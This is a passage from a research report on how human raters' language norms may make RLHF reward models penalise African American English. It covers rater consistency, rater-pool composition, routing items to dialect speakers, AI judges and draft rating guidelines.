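Extra ratings from the same people help less and less, and with fewer than 170 raters, no number of ratings would be enough to draw conclusions about raters in general. Reusing the same few pairs causes the same problem, since raters may be reacting to something peculiar to one answer, such as the one about deserts. But a developer who gets most of its labels from 20 regular raters only needs to know what those 20 do, and can learn that by collecting more ratings from each of them.

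### Why raters should see some pairs twice

Suppose SAE wins 60% of the hidden pairs. This could happen because every rater has a mild lean and chooses SAE 60% of the time, or because 60% of the raters always choose SAE and the rest always choose AAE. The labels have the same average in both cases, but guidelines might sway raters with a mild lean more easily than raters with a fixed view. Showing each rater the same pair again after a delay distinguishes the two cases. Raters with a mild lean would repeat their choice 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and raters with a fixed view would repeat it every time.

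Actual raters seem to fall in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats, the rate expected if people choose their favourite 80% of the time. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", too few to rule out coin flips. Many judgements about a matched pair would probably be "slightly better" ones.

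Unstable labels also make a norm harder to detect. If 30% of the labels were coin flips, a true 60% preference for SAE would appear as 57%, and detecting it would take about twice as many ratings.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined such instability in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) by comparing the scores one person gave to the same or very similar items. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training procedure that uses preference labels.) In PRISM, a preference dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of these comparisons. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%. One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and so probably had no real preference about it.

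Removing inconsistent raters could strengthen a dialect norm. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect people who interpret "helpful" in their own way and stick to it, so a rater who always rejects AAE would pass. Suppose half the raters always choose SAE and the other half have no preference and choose at random. SAE wins 75% of the time, but if the developer drops everyone who answers inconsistently, it wins 100% of the time. Similarly, in PluriHarms, the more consistent people gave higher harm ratings, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Repeated pairs are therefore useful for measuring how stable a preference is, but a poor basis for deciding whose preferences to keep.

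Most existing data can't support these checks. The widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same response twice, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public data do not reliably identify the raters.

### Looking for the norm in existing labels

With no access to raters, a researcher can still look for a dialect penalty in finished preference data. The usual tool is a regression that predicts each choice from the differences between the two responses:

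log-odds that A wins = a × (difference in AAE features) + b × (difference in correctness) + c × (difference in length) + ...

A negative *a* would mean that responses with more AAE features lose more often than their correctness and length would predict. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a linear preference model of this kind with 50 automatically discovered features. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, educational content had the largest positive coefficient (0.283), and signs of a misunderstanding had a negative one (-0.215). A researcher could add a count of AAE features to such a model with little extra work.

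The result would be hard to interpret, because nobody assigned AAE to these responses at random. Suppose raters don't mind AAE, but the AAE responses in a dataset come mostly from weaker language models, and their lower quality reduces their reward by 0.5. If the measure of correctness captures only half of that difference, the regression may attribute the other 0.25 to dialect.

Controlling for too much causes the opposite error. NVIDIA's raters score each response for coherence, and using those scores to control for quality can hide the raters' norm. If they give "the air so dry" a low coherence score because they think it is bad English, the control already includes the norm, and the coefficient on dialect could be zero even in a dataset where the norm is strong.

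An average near zero can also hide effects that depend on context. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between raters' choices and a response's politeness (-0.007) or sentiment (0.017), yet it argues that such features help to predict choices when combined with others. Raters might welcome AAE in song lyrics and reject it in medical advice, and a single coefficient would average the two. So a regression is a quick way to decide which datasets deserve a closer look, but it can't establish whether raters penalize AAE.

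### The decisive experiment

To show that raters' norms cause a reward model's penalty, researchers would have to change the labels and nothing else. They could take one base model, a large set of ordinary preference pairs with fixed labels, and 2,000 further pairs that compare SAE with AAE. AAE speakers would write or check the AAE responses. The researchers would then train a series of reward models that differ only in who labelled those 2,000 pairs:

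| Labels on the dialect pairs | What the reward model's penalty would show |
|---|---|
| None (pairs left out) | The penalty that arises from the base model and ordinary pairs |
| Coin flips | How much of it remains when the labels favour neither variety |
| The developer's usual raters | The effect of their norms, compared with coin flips |
| Raters who speak AAE | Whether a different pool changes the penalty |
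| The usual raters, told that dialect features are not errors | Whether guidelines change it |
| An AI judge | Whether replacing the raters changes it |

Only the dialect pairs are labeled by coin flip, because if every label were random, the reward model would learn nothing about quality and a small dialect gap would mean little. If the penalty were the same under coin flips as under the usual raters' labels, those raters' choices between SAE and AAE would not be its cause. Their norms might still enter through ordinary pairs, for example if a dislike of typing errors carried over to AAE phrases such as "the air so dry". A second round in which each pool also labels the ordinary pairs would test for that.

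The researchers would compare the reward models on new matched pairs that people had written as answers to real prompts. They would subtract scores only between answers to the same prompt, and would train each version several times because chance differences between training runs can also change the scores. Rater pools may also differ in consistency, and a reward model trained on noisier labels will have smaller score gaps of every kind, so reporting the dialect gap as a fraction of the gap for a plain factual error would help.

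With 2,000 independent labels per pool, the sampling error in the difference between two pools' penalties would be about 0.06. If AAE speakers chose SAE 50% of the time and the usual raters chose it 60% of the time, the expected difference in penalties would be 0.41, which would be easy to detect. Detecting a difference between 50% and 52.4% would require about 6,800 labels from each pool.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment for dialect. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the study therefore can't show where dialect disparities enter, but plans controlled experiments to find out. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compares toxicity labels from a general pool of raters with labels from pools chosen by identity, which corresponds to the labelling half of the experiment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trains models, and compares those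 tuned on preferences from all PRISM participants with those tuned on preferences from more representative groups. But the participants rated their own conversations, so changing the raters also changed the training examples.

The closest precedent is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), in which researchers tuned seven kinds of model on feedback from different demographic groups, including Black and white raters. Models tuned on women's feedback about toxicity were slightly less toxic than those tuned on men's (a difference of 0.035, p = 0.002), so who supplies the labels can evidently affect the finished model. But tuning on women's toxicity feedback had no significant effect on emotional awareness, the other quality they measured. A developer who changes the rater pool for some other purpose should not assume that the dialect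 penalty will change too.

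## Choosing the rater pool

If a developer's usual raters penalize AAE, hiring some who don't has a limited effect, because the reward model fits the average of everyone's labels. Recruiting AAE speakers can even make the penalty worse, since they too tend to prefer chatbots that write SAE.

### How far new raters dilute a norm

Suppose the usual raters choose the SAE version of a matched pair 70% of the time, and the new raters have no preference. If the new raters give 20% of the labels, SAE wins

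0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

or 66% of the time. If they give half the labels, SAE wins 60% of the time.

| Labels from neutral raters | SAE wins | Reward gap | Odds factor, β = 0.5 | Odds factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 5.4 | about 4,800 |
| 12% | 68% | 0.74 | 4.4 | about 1,600 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 | 3.8 | about 760 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 2.3 | 58 |

The 12% row shows roughly the result for a pool that mirrors the US population. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, put Black Americans at about 13.6% of the population and cite estimates that 80 to 90% of them speak AAE. Even this representative pool would have nearly the same dialect penalty as before.

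To remove the penalty, the new raters would have to favour AAE. If they gave half the labels, they would need to choose AAE 70% of the time. If they gave 20%, SAE would still win 56% of the pairs even if they chose AAE every time. Majority voting can also cancel the benefit of adding neutral raters. With 20% neutral raters, SAE wins 73% of three-person votes, more than the 70% it won with single labels from the original pool.

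All of this assumes that the new raters are neutral. Recruiting in more countries doesn't ensure that, because people who learned a standard variety at school may share the norm. Recruiting by race doesn't ensure it either. In the study by Sap and colleagues, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts.

### Quotas and routing

A developer can use a quota to fix the share of AAE speakers in advance. Finding them seems feasible at an ordinary wage. For *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 AAE speakers at $15 an hour through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They invited people who identified as Black American, then asked them how often they used AAE, how well they understood it and how likely they were to use some example phrases.

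Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) were stricter in *Finding A Voice*, accepting only students who had grown up around AAE, had used it for at least the past five years and still used it often, in at least three settings. After some students dropped out, the researchers had 12 raters for one experiment and 8 for another. A developer who applied the same test nationally would find far more people, but recruiting them would take longer than hiring whoever is available.

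The arithmetic above still applies to a quota of 20%. Routing avoids this problem by sending each item to raters who know its language variety, so AAE speakers would judge every pair that contains AAE and everyone else would judge the rest. The AAE speakers' labels would then largely determine how the reward model scores AAE, because the other pairs contain no direct information about it. If those speakers were neutral between AAE and SAE, SAE would win 50% of the matched pairs, however small a share of the workforce they made up.

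The best evidence for routing sentences to raters who speak their dialect comes from Arabic. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, studied 15 datasets whose developers had assigned sentences at random to speakers of different dialects. They used a program to score each sentence from 0 (Modern Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), then checked how often all the labellers agreed. Agreement fell markedly as sentences became more dialectal in 8 of the 12 cases where the task was something other than identifying the dialect, such as detecting sarcasm or hate speech.

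Agreement probably fell because some labellers did not fully understand the sentences. It fell most consistently for labels such as "not sarcastic" and "non-offensive", which require understanding the whole sentence, whereas one familiar insult can be enough to mark a sentence as offensive. Raters also need to understand the whole of the tenant's question, "My landlord be cutting the heat off", to judge an answer to it.

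Keleg and colleagues did not know which dialects the labellers spoke, so they could not show directly that native speakers did better. But they cite two earlier studies in which labellers judged sarcasm more accurately, and hate speech more leniently, in their own dialect. Arabic dialects can also be much harder for outsiders to understand than AAE is for most Americans. The case for routing AAE is therefore strongest for prompts that outsiders misread, and weaker for sentences like "the air so dry", which outsiders understand but may dislike.

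The main difficulties in routing are finding the dialect items and finding the speakers. To reduce the need for dialect speakers, Keleg and colleagues recommend routing only strongly dialectal sentences. In 6 of their datasets, more than half the sentences were close enough to the standard for any Arabic speaker to label. Strongly dialectal sentences are also the easiest to identify automatically. Identification is still unreliable in English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on conversations in nine national varieties, and the best model identified only about 70% correctly. The test did not include AAE.

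Routing would also let a few people set the score for a variety that millions speak, and those people may not agree. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), people judging African American texts agreed well on whether a text was in the dialect (a kappa of 0.75). They barely agreed on whether it was appropriate (0.19), and agreed no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes (-0.02). The researchers had expected this, because people's attitudes to language differ. Two groups of twelve routed raters could therefore produce quite different labels.

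### Modelling groups separately

A developer can also keep the existing raters and change how much each group counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer then chooses a jury, for example one in which half the members are AAE speakers, and uses the jury's predicted verdict. If the AAE speakers choose SAE half the time and the others choose it 70% of the time, SAE gets 60% of the jury's predicted votes, even if AAE speakers gave only 5% of the original labels.

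The predictions can only be as good as the labels behind them. If AAE speakers have judged hardly any AAE, the model has little basis for predicting how they would judge it. Gordon and colleagues, who worked on toxic comments, also acknowledge that taking proper account of minority groups lowers the classifier's measured performance. They argue that no classifier can please every user, so "we have to make a choice". Jury learning makes that choice visible, but someone still has to select the jurors.

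The second method, from Ramesh and colleagues (2024), prioritizes the groups whose preferences the policy fits worst. A simplified version would minimize the larger of two groups' losses. Suppose again that one group chooses SAE 70% of the time and the other is neutral. The neutral group's choices are effectively coin flips, so its loss is larger whenever the model favours SAE at all. This version would therefore set the reward gap to zero, even if the neutral group is tiny.

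This method responds to how hard a group's choices are to predict, regardless of whether the group is disadvantaged, so it won't necessarily protect a minority. If AAE speakers chose SAE 80% of the time and everyone else chose it 70% of the time, the same calculation would settle on 70% and disregard the AAE speakers' stronger preference. Neither method seems to have been tested on dialect.

### Datasets that identify their raters

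A developer can weight groups differently only if it knows who gave each label. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024), in which people scored replies in their own conversations, is the best-known attempt to collect preferences from a wide range of people. Coyne names PRISM and PERSONA, a 2025 testbed, among the few efforts to make preference data more diverse or representative.

These projects have mostly sought diversity in where raters live. Mire and colleagues credit them with challenging the assumption that preferences from dominant speech communities hold in other regions, but note that AAE and other varieties tied to social groups remain understudied. NVIDIA's more recent dataset also reports only its raters' locations, not which varieties of English they speak.

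Sandoval and colleagues collected data closer to what a developer would need. They recruited 228 Black Americans, all familiar with AAE, who gave 8,654 judgements of 1,357 texts in AAE and SAE. The participants judged whether each text was coherent, sounded authentic or would offend them if a chatbot wrote it. They did not choose the better of two answers, so a developer cannot use the data to train an ordinary reward model. A developer could easily add the missing information about raters to a preference dataset, because a few questions like those of Basoah and colleagues would show which raters speak AAE and which only understand it.

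### What speakers want from a chatbot

Hiring AAE speakers as raters might strengthen the preference for SAE. Finch and colleagues had their 12 AAE-speaking students rate conversations between users and chatbots, in settings such as healthcare, education and customer service, on five-point scales. The students compared an SAE version with nine AAE versions, because each of three language models had rewritten the chatbot's lines in light, medium and heavy AAE. They rated the SAE version highest on every measure of how well the chatbot served the user, and their ratings generally fell as the AAE became heavier.

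Much of the heavy AAE was probably bad AAE. The models respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn on average, and the students said most of the models sounded like a young man, although the researchers had asked for a middle-aged woman. Mire and colleagues' converted responses had a similar problem with spelling.

The results changed when the chatbots spoke aloud. Eight students, some of whom had also rated the text, preferred an African American voice to a standard American voice when both read the same SAE text. With a little AAE added, the African American voice still scored higher than the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot. These students therefore did not object to every sign of Black speech in a machine, but eight people at one university are a small sample.

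Basoah and colleagues had many more participants and a more practical task. People watched a short video, then answered hard questions about details such as the colour of a watch. An AI agent offered help in AAE or SAE without revealing its answer, and participants chose whether to use that answer or work it out themselves. AAE speakers relied slightly more on the SAE agent (d = 0.12), trusted it more (0.19) and found it more satisfying (0.20). They favoured the SAE agent more clearly when asked directly which one they preferred (0.44).

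The researchers ran a parallel study with 487 speakers of queer slang, who had no significant preference between an agent that used the slang and one that used SAE. A general dislike of chatbots that imitate their users therefore doesn't fully explain the preference for SAE.

The variety people want also depends on context. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety they would want in seven situations. Respondents tended to want SAE for formal tasks such as email and were more open to AAE in casual situations such as text messages. Many wanted an option to switch. On average, participants in the rating study did not find AAE written by language models mocking or offensive when it continued an interview with a Black speaker, even though they thought it contained more AAE features than the real transcripts. The models had been given examples of real AAE first, and an interview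 is a more natural place for AAE than a customer service chat.

Speakers of other varieties also seem to want an assistant that doesn't talk quite as they do. Oh and colleagues had language models write answers in two dialect versions. One used features that ordinary speakers use, while the other kept only the grammatical features that native speakers, many of them linguists, thought suitable for an assistant. In an Australian answer about a road trip, both versions use "car parks" and "service stations", but only the first uses "youse" and the filler "like".

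Native speakers of six varieties of English compared 100 such pairs per variety. On average, they preferred the restrained version in 80.65% of pairs and the version written the way users write in 4.23%. Support for the restrained version ranged from 99% for Irish English to 53% for Indian English, where raters had no preference in 41% of pairs.

Both versions were in dialect, so this is not evidence that the speakers wanted SAE. The instructions may also have influenced them. In a companion comparison, which the researchers describe as similar, raters read that a model "generally should not" use nonstandard constructions. The result may not apply to AAE, which was not among the six varieties. An Australian assistant can drop "youse" and still sound Australian, because Australia has its own standard spelling and vocabulary. Written AAE differs from SAE largely in its grammar, so a version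 without the stigmatized grammar might be hard to tell from SAE.

### Whether to honour the preference

These results can be read to mean that AAE speakers know what they want and developers should respect it. One participant in the study by Basoah and colleagues disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Overruling speakers who feel this way for the sake of linguistic equality would be patronizing.

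Another possible explanation for the participants' preference for Standard American English (SAE) is that these speakers of African American English (AAE) have absorbed the same language ideology as everyone else. One participant wrote that the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". Finch and colleagues suggest that people have come to expect SAE after decades of technology that uses it, and that their preferences might change with exposure to other varieties. If this explanation is right, a reward model trained on AAE speakers' choices passes on a prejudice against their own speech and makes SAE seem still more natural to the next users.

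The comments don't settle which reading is right. Only about 1.6% described AAE as improper, and about 1.4% called the agent disrespectful. Far more (15.6%) said the SAE agent was easy to understand, which could be a practical point or a polite way of expressing the norm. Another 8.8% said the AAE agent resonated with them. The speech experiment is some evidence that appropriation isn't the complete explanation, since the students liked a synthetic Black voice, which is also an imitation. It fits the second reading rather well, because the most successful combination used that voice without AAE grammar. But the result also has a simpler explanation, which is that the voice was better done than the written AAE.

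An experiment could further distinguish between these explanations. AAE speakers would all rate the same well-written AAE answers, but some would be told that a Black teacher wrote them and others that a chatbot did. If raters marked down only the answers attributed to the chatbot, they would be objecting to a machine using AAE. If they also marked down those attributed to the teacher, standard language ideology would be the better explanation.

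Developers can act on part of this before the result is in. Even if the preference for SAE deserves full respect, it is about how a chatbot should talk in certain situations. It doesn't justify misreading a prompt written in AAE, or scoring an AAE answer low when the user asked for one. Penalizing AAE unconditionally would also go against the wishes of the many participants who wanted to choose for themselves.

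### What the raters are there to do

Whose preference should count depends partly on why a developer consults raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement, answering as the designers would if they had the time. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, in which case their decision counts because they represent the public, whether or not it is otherwise correct.

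The right pool depends on the raters' role. Raters who extend the designers' judgement should agree with the designers, so it makes sense to remove those who often disagree. Raters who supply evidence about a fact need relevant knowledge. Those who supply evidence about a community's views should be representative of it or know it well, and disagreement among them is part of the finding. Raters with authority should be a random, representative sample, and the designers should not overrule them merely for disagreeing.

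Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into separate questions and choosing a role for each, and language variety divides up quite naturally:

| Question | Role that fits | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is "the air so dry" a mistake in AAE? | Evidence about a fact | People who know the rules of AAE |
| Does the answer address what the tenant meant by "be cutting the heat off"? | Evidence about a fact | AAE speakers |
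| Does this AAE answer sound like mockery? | Evidence about a community's views | A broad sample of AAE speakers |
| Which variety should the assistant use by default? | Disputed | Depends on the argument below |

The first two questions have correct answers, and raters from a general pool aren't especially likely to know them. AAE speakers can tell a dialect feature from a typing error even if they prefer replies in SAE, so the case for hiring them to answer these questions doesn't depend on what they want from a chatbot.

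It is harder to decide which kind of rater should judge the default variety. Coyne treats tone as mainly for the designers to decide, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds, and would leave it to raters who extend the designers' judgement. But Coyne also says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community believes, which calls for evidence about that community. Choosing between SAE and AAE is in one sense a matter of style, but it affects a group's standing in a way that choosing between a cheerful and a neutral tone does not. It therefore seems better to rely on evidence from users, and to let the designers decide where users are divided.

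Authority to decide on users' behalf is an imperfect basis for choosing raters. A representative American panel would be about 12% AAE speakers, who would lose any simple majority vote on how to treat their own variety. A panel of only AAE speakers could speak for them, but would not represent the assistant's other users. Coyne notes that minorities may need more influence than their numbers give them, and that combining votes fairly raises a further moral question.

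Confusing the roles can undo the benefit of a well-chosen pool. If a developer recruits AAE speakers for their knowledge of the variety, then drops those who disagree with the company's staff, those who remain will add the least. Coyne also warns against advertising raters' independence while controlling the result. A company that selected raters who shared its taste could not fairly say that the public had chosen SAE.

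Developers can let users choose which variety the assistant replies in, rather than leaving the default entirely to raters. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) argues that all speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, though not all need one. Raters would then judge how well the assistant answers in the chosen variety, and those judging AAE should be people who speak it.

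## Guidelines and training data that separate content from form

Raters can't judge whether an AAE answer is good until the developer has decided which variety the assistant should use. If the assistant should always use SAE, an AAE answer breaks a rule however accurate it is, but if the assistant should match the user's variety, the same answer may be better than an SAE one. When guidelines don't specify the variety, each rater has to decide alone, and a rater who thinks AAE is bad English will decide against it.

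### Which variety the assistant should use

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a professional tone as the default. Replies should be polite enough for a user to show to a teacher or doctor, with "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation". The phrase doesn't specify which dialect's grammar counts as correct. Most readers would take it to mean SAE, but someone who knows AAE could fairly say that "the air so dry" is correct too.

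Users can change the assistant's tone through how they write. If a user opens with "yooooooooo", OpenAI wants the assistant to answer "Yo! What's up?" and regards a formal greeting as a mistake. The rule for speech is stricter. The assistant should change its accent only if the user explicitly asks, and it should then change only the accent, without adding stereotypes or new vocabulary. It should not adopt a Nepalese accent because a user asks about Mount Everest.

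AAE falls between these two rules. Like a casual tone, it appears in written messages, and like an accent, it belongs to a group of people. Under the tone rule, the assistant would answer an AAE message in AAE, while under the accent rule it would use AAE only when asked. The accent rule seems the better guide, because a misplaced "Yo" rarely offends anyone but a poor imitation of AAE can sound like mockery, and because many AAE speakers prefer a chatbot that writes SAE. OpenAI also warns against suggesting recipes to match a user's traditional clothing, and switching to AAE because a user has mentioned being Black would be the same kind of mistake.

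OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The main changes listed there concern topics such as teenage users and false premises, not dialect.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) discusses a business that tells Claude to "Respond only in formal English", after which a user writes in French. Claude should consider whether the business was asking for formality or for English, and if it can't tell, it might reply formally in both languages. A user who writes in AAE raises a similar question, because "formal English" could mean "no slang" or SAE. Replying twice would make little sense, since nearly all AAE speakers read SAE easily.

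Editing tasks need their own rule, such as OpenAI's guidance that an assistant transforming a text should change only what the user asked it to change. If a user asks for line numbers on an AAE poem, the response should therefore keep every habitual "be", and raters should prefer it to one that "cleans up" the poem.

A reasonable policy would be for the assistant to write SAE by default and switch when the user asks, and for raters to accept a natural AAE reply to an AAE prompt without requiring one. People who think an SAE default reinforces standard language ideology might prefer an assistant that always replies in the user's dialect. Raters can apply either policy if the guidelines state it.

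### Telling raters what they are reading

Raters also have to recognise dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether telling people about a tweet's dialect changes how they label it. They chose 1,351 tweets from two collections, with a mix of dialects and earlier labels such as "offensive" and "hateful". MTurk workers judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

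Separate groups of workers saw the tweets under three conditions, and each tweet got five labels per condition. The control group saw no information about dialect. A second group saw the tweet's likely dialect, as estimated by a computer program, with instructions to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race, again based on the dialect. These are the results for the AAE tweets:

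| Answer | Control | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

On a scale of 0 ("no"), 0.5 ("maybe") and 1 ("yes"), the average rating for offending anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both informed groups. The average rating for personal offence fell significantly only in the race group, from 0.33 to 0.25.

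All three groups judged the same tweets, so the text can't explain the difference. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reasonably concludes that part of the problem lies in the labelling. But informed workers still said that about a third of the AAE tweets could offend someone. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) overstates the result by citing the experiment as evidence that properly informed raters do not mark such comments as abusive.

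It is also unclear whether the informed labels were more accurate, because some of the tweets probably were offensive and the experiment had no independent standard for deciding which. Sap and colleagues add that the workers, 75% of whom were white, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

A preference rater might respond differently to the same information. Both informed groups had to think about the author's race, so the experiment did not test information about dialect alone. A chatbot has no race, and a rater who makes allowances for a Black author may not do so for a chatbot. The information that carries over most naturally to preference rating is that a sentence follows the rules of a variety the rater may not know.

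Telling workers the dialect cut the odds of a "yes" to the question about offending anyone from 0.74 to 0.49. If a rater's odds of choosing SAE fell by the same proportion, a 60% preference for SAE would become an even split. In their 2021 study, Sap and colleagues recommend hiring labellers who speak AAE or understand that it isn't inherently toxic, and suggest giving labellers this kind of dialect information as another option.

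### Telling an AI judge to ignore dialect

A developer who uses an AI judge can put the instruction in its prompt. Siedahmed and colleagues tried this when GPT-4o graded their 394 maths answers, along with the copies in which they had standardized one dialect feature. One prompt did not mention dialect. The other listed four features of AAE and told the model not to grade students on them. These are the average grades, out of 4, at the setting used for the main comparisons:

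| Prompt | Original answers | Partly standardized copies |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of dialect | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Instruction to ignore AAE | 1.70 | 1.67 |

The prompt with the instruction raised grades by 0.34 on the originals and, according to the paper's own test, by 0.26 on the copies, both highly significant increases. But there was no significant dialect gap for the instruction to remove, since under the first prompt the originals scored only 0.02 below the copies in the paired test (p = 0.713).

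The two prompts differed in more than the dialect instruction. The first required correct work "with complete explanation or justification" for a 4. The second dropped the requirement for a complete explanation, so a correct answer with little explanation could earn a 4. Many of the students' answers were as brief as "He done more than Andre", and an easier rubric could raise the grades of such answers in any dialect. The second prompt also described the students as 7th graders instead of middle schoolers, which may have changed the standard GPT-4o applied to them.

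If the instruction had removed a penalty on the four features, the originals should have gained more than the copies. They did, by 0.08 based on the reported gains, but by only 0.05 based on the change in the gap between originals and copies (from -0.02 to 0.03), which measures the same thing. The paper reports no significance test of this extra gain. Siedahmed and colleagues point out that many copies still contained other AAE features, so part of the gain on the copies could also be due to the instruction. The design can't separate that effect from the effect of the easier rubric.

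A cleaner test would use one rubric with and without the dialect instruction, and would include answers that contain no AAE. If those answers gained as much as the rest, the instruction would only be making the grader more lenient in general. That matters in a classroom, but it would not affect preference labels, because it raises both responses' scores without changing their order.

Somewhat better evidence comes from essay grading. Siedahmed and colleagues report that Ocumpaugh and others told GPT-4 about features of AAE and asked it to grade as if the students had been told to write in their own voice. This reduced the model's bias against AAE but did not eliminate it.

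### Separate scores

When raters give only an overall choice, any dislike of a response's form affects the label. Separate scores for content and form let raters record that dislike separately. Coyne, who favours separate scores, notes that small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. "Which best fits company policy?" encourages raters to answer on the designers' behalf, while "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" draws on their own knowledge. Similarly, "Which is better written?" would encourage raters to apply their own language norms, while "What would this user misunderstand?" would direct their attention to the reader.

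Suppose a rater gives the SAE answer about deserts 5 each for accuracy, helpfulness and form, and the AAE answer 5, 5 and 3. Averaging the scores puts the SAE answer ahead, 5 to 4.33. If the developer leaves form out of the average, the answers tie. NVIDIA's raters already score several qualities separately, but they then compare the two responses overall, and form can still affect the label at that step.

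Leaving out the form score works only if raters have kept form out of the other scores. The science teachers' norms about wording affected their judgements of content, and a rater who lowers the AAE answer's helpfulness score to 4 because it "sounds wrong" makes the same mistake. Developers can measure this effect with matched pairs of answers that make the same claims in different forms. Any consistent gap between the two answers' accuracy scores must come from form.

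They could also have one group of raters score each response's accuracy by reading an SAE version, while AAE speakers judge the original. This would cost more, and someone would have to check that the SAE version kept the meaning.

The university staff in Lindsey and Crusan's study were harsher on international writers when they marked each quality separately, perhaps because separate marks drew attention to grammar that a holistic reader would have forgiven. The Georgia graders scored holistically and were not forgiving toward AAE, so the pattern may not apply to dialect. Still, separate scores are probably useful mainly because developers can discard the score for form, and less because they make raters fairer.

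Training raters to score form consistently requires agreement on how to score it. *Redefining Correctness in Writing Assessments*, presented in April 2026, suggests that even specialists lack this agreement. In a three-round Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions repeatedly to work toward consensus, nine experts considered features of nonmainstream American English in students' writing. They reached high consensus on how to classify 75% of the features, mostly as language variation, and identified only one as a possible sign of a language disorder. But they reached high agreement on how to score only 40% of them.

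Someone can know that habitual "be" is a dialect feature and still not know whether to deduct points for it. A guideline limited to "AAE is not an error" would leave raters with much the same problem as the panel. Part of the panel's difficulty may come from schools, which are supposed to respect students' varieties and also teach them SAE. The experts' most frequent teaching recommendation was code-switching, or moving between varieties to suit the setting. Developers have no students to teach, so they can settle how to score dialect features by deciding what the assistant is for.

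### A sample guideline

The following draft assumes an assistant that writes SAE by default:

1. Work out what the user means. If you are unsure of a construction, pass the item to a rater who knows the variety.
2. Score accuracy. Ignore grammar and spelling unless they change what the response claims.
3. Score helpfulness. If the user asked for a particular variety, count the use of another one against the response. If you find the wording unclear, write down what this user would misunderstand.
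4. Score fit. Where the user has made no request, SAE fits a prompt in SAE, and both varieties fit a prompt in AAE.
5. Score form by the rules of the response's own variety. "Nights be cold" is correct in AAE. "Teh air" is an error in any variety.
6. Compare accuracy and helpfulness first, then fit, then form. If the responses are still equal, mark a tie. Do not break it by taste.

The two answers about desert nights, one beginning "Desert nights are usually cold" and the other "Desert nights be cold", give the same correct explanation, and each follows the rules of its own variety. The label therefore depends on what the user wrote.

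| The user's prompt | What separates the answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Why do deserts get so cold at night?" | SAE fits the prompt | SAE preferred |
| "How come it be so cold in the desert at night?" | Nothing | Tie |
| The same question, plus "Answer how I talk" | The user asked for AAE | AAE preferred |

Under NVIDIA's tie-breaking rule, a rater could have chosen the SAE answer in the second case by counting "be cold" as an error. The draft prevents this by including both a description of the feature and an instruction for handling it.

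Pairs of the kind in the first row could bias a reward model towards SAE if they dominated the training data. Suppose 90% of a dataset's dialect pairs had SAE prompts, 5% had AAE prompts without a request and 5% had requests for AAE. The SAE response would win 92.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A reward model whose dialect preference didn't depend on the prompt would learn a gap of ln(0.925/0.075), or about 2.5, in favour of SAE everywhere. A developer could avoid this by leaving most pairs of the first kind out of the training data. Removing them would have little effect on responses to SAE prompts, because language models rarely answer those in AAE.

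Raters who are anxious not to seem prejudiced might follow the draft guidelines too eagerly and choose an AAE answer even when it is wrong. To check, a developer could give the new guidelines to half the raters and hide both ordinary matched pairs and pairs in which the AAE answer also contains a false claim, such as that deserts cool down because sand reflects moonlight, in everyone's queue. If the guidelines work, raters who have them should mark more ties on the matched pairs than the other raters do, and reject the false answers just as often.

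### Teaching the reward model that two forms are equal

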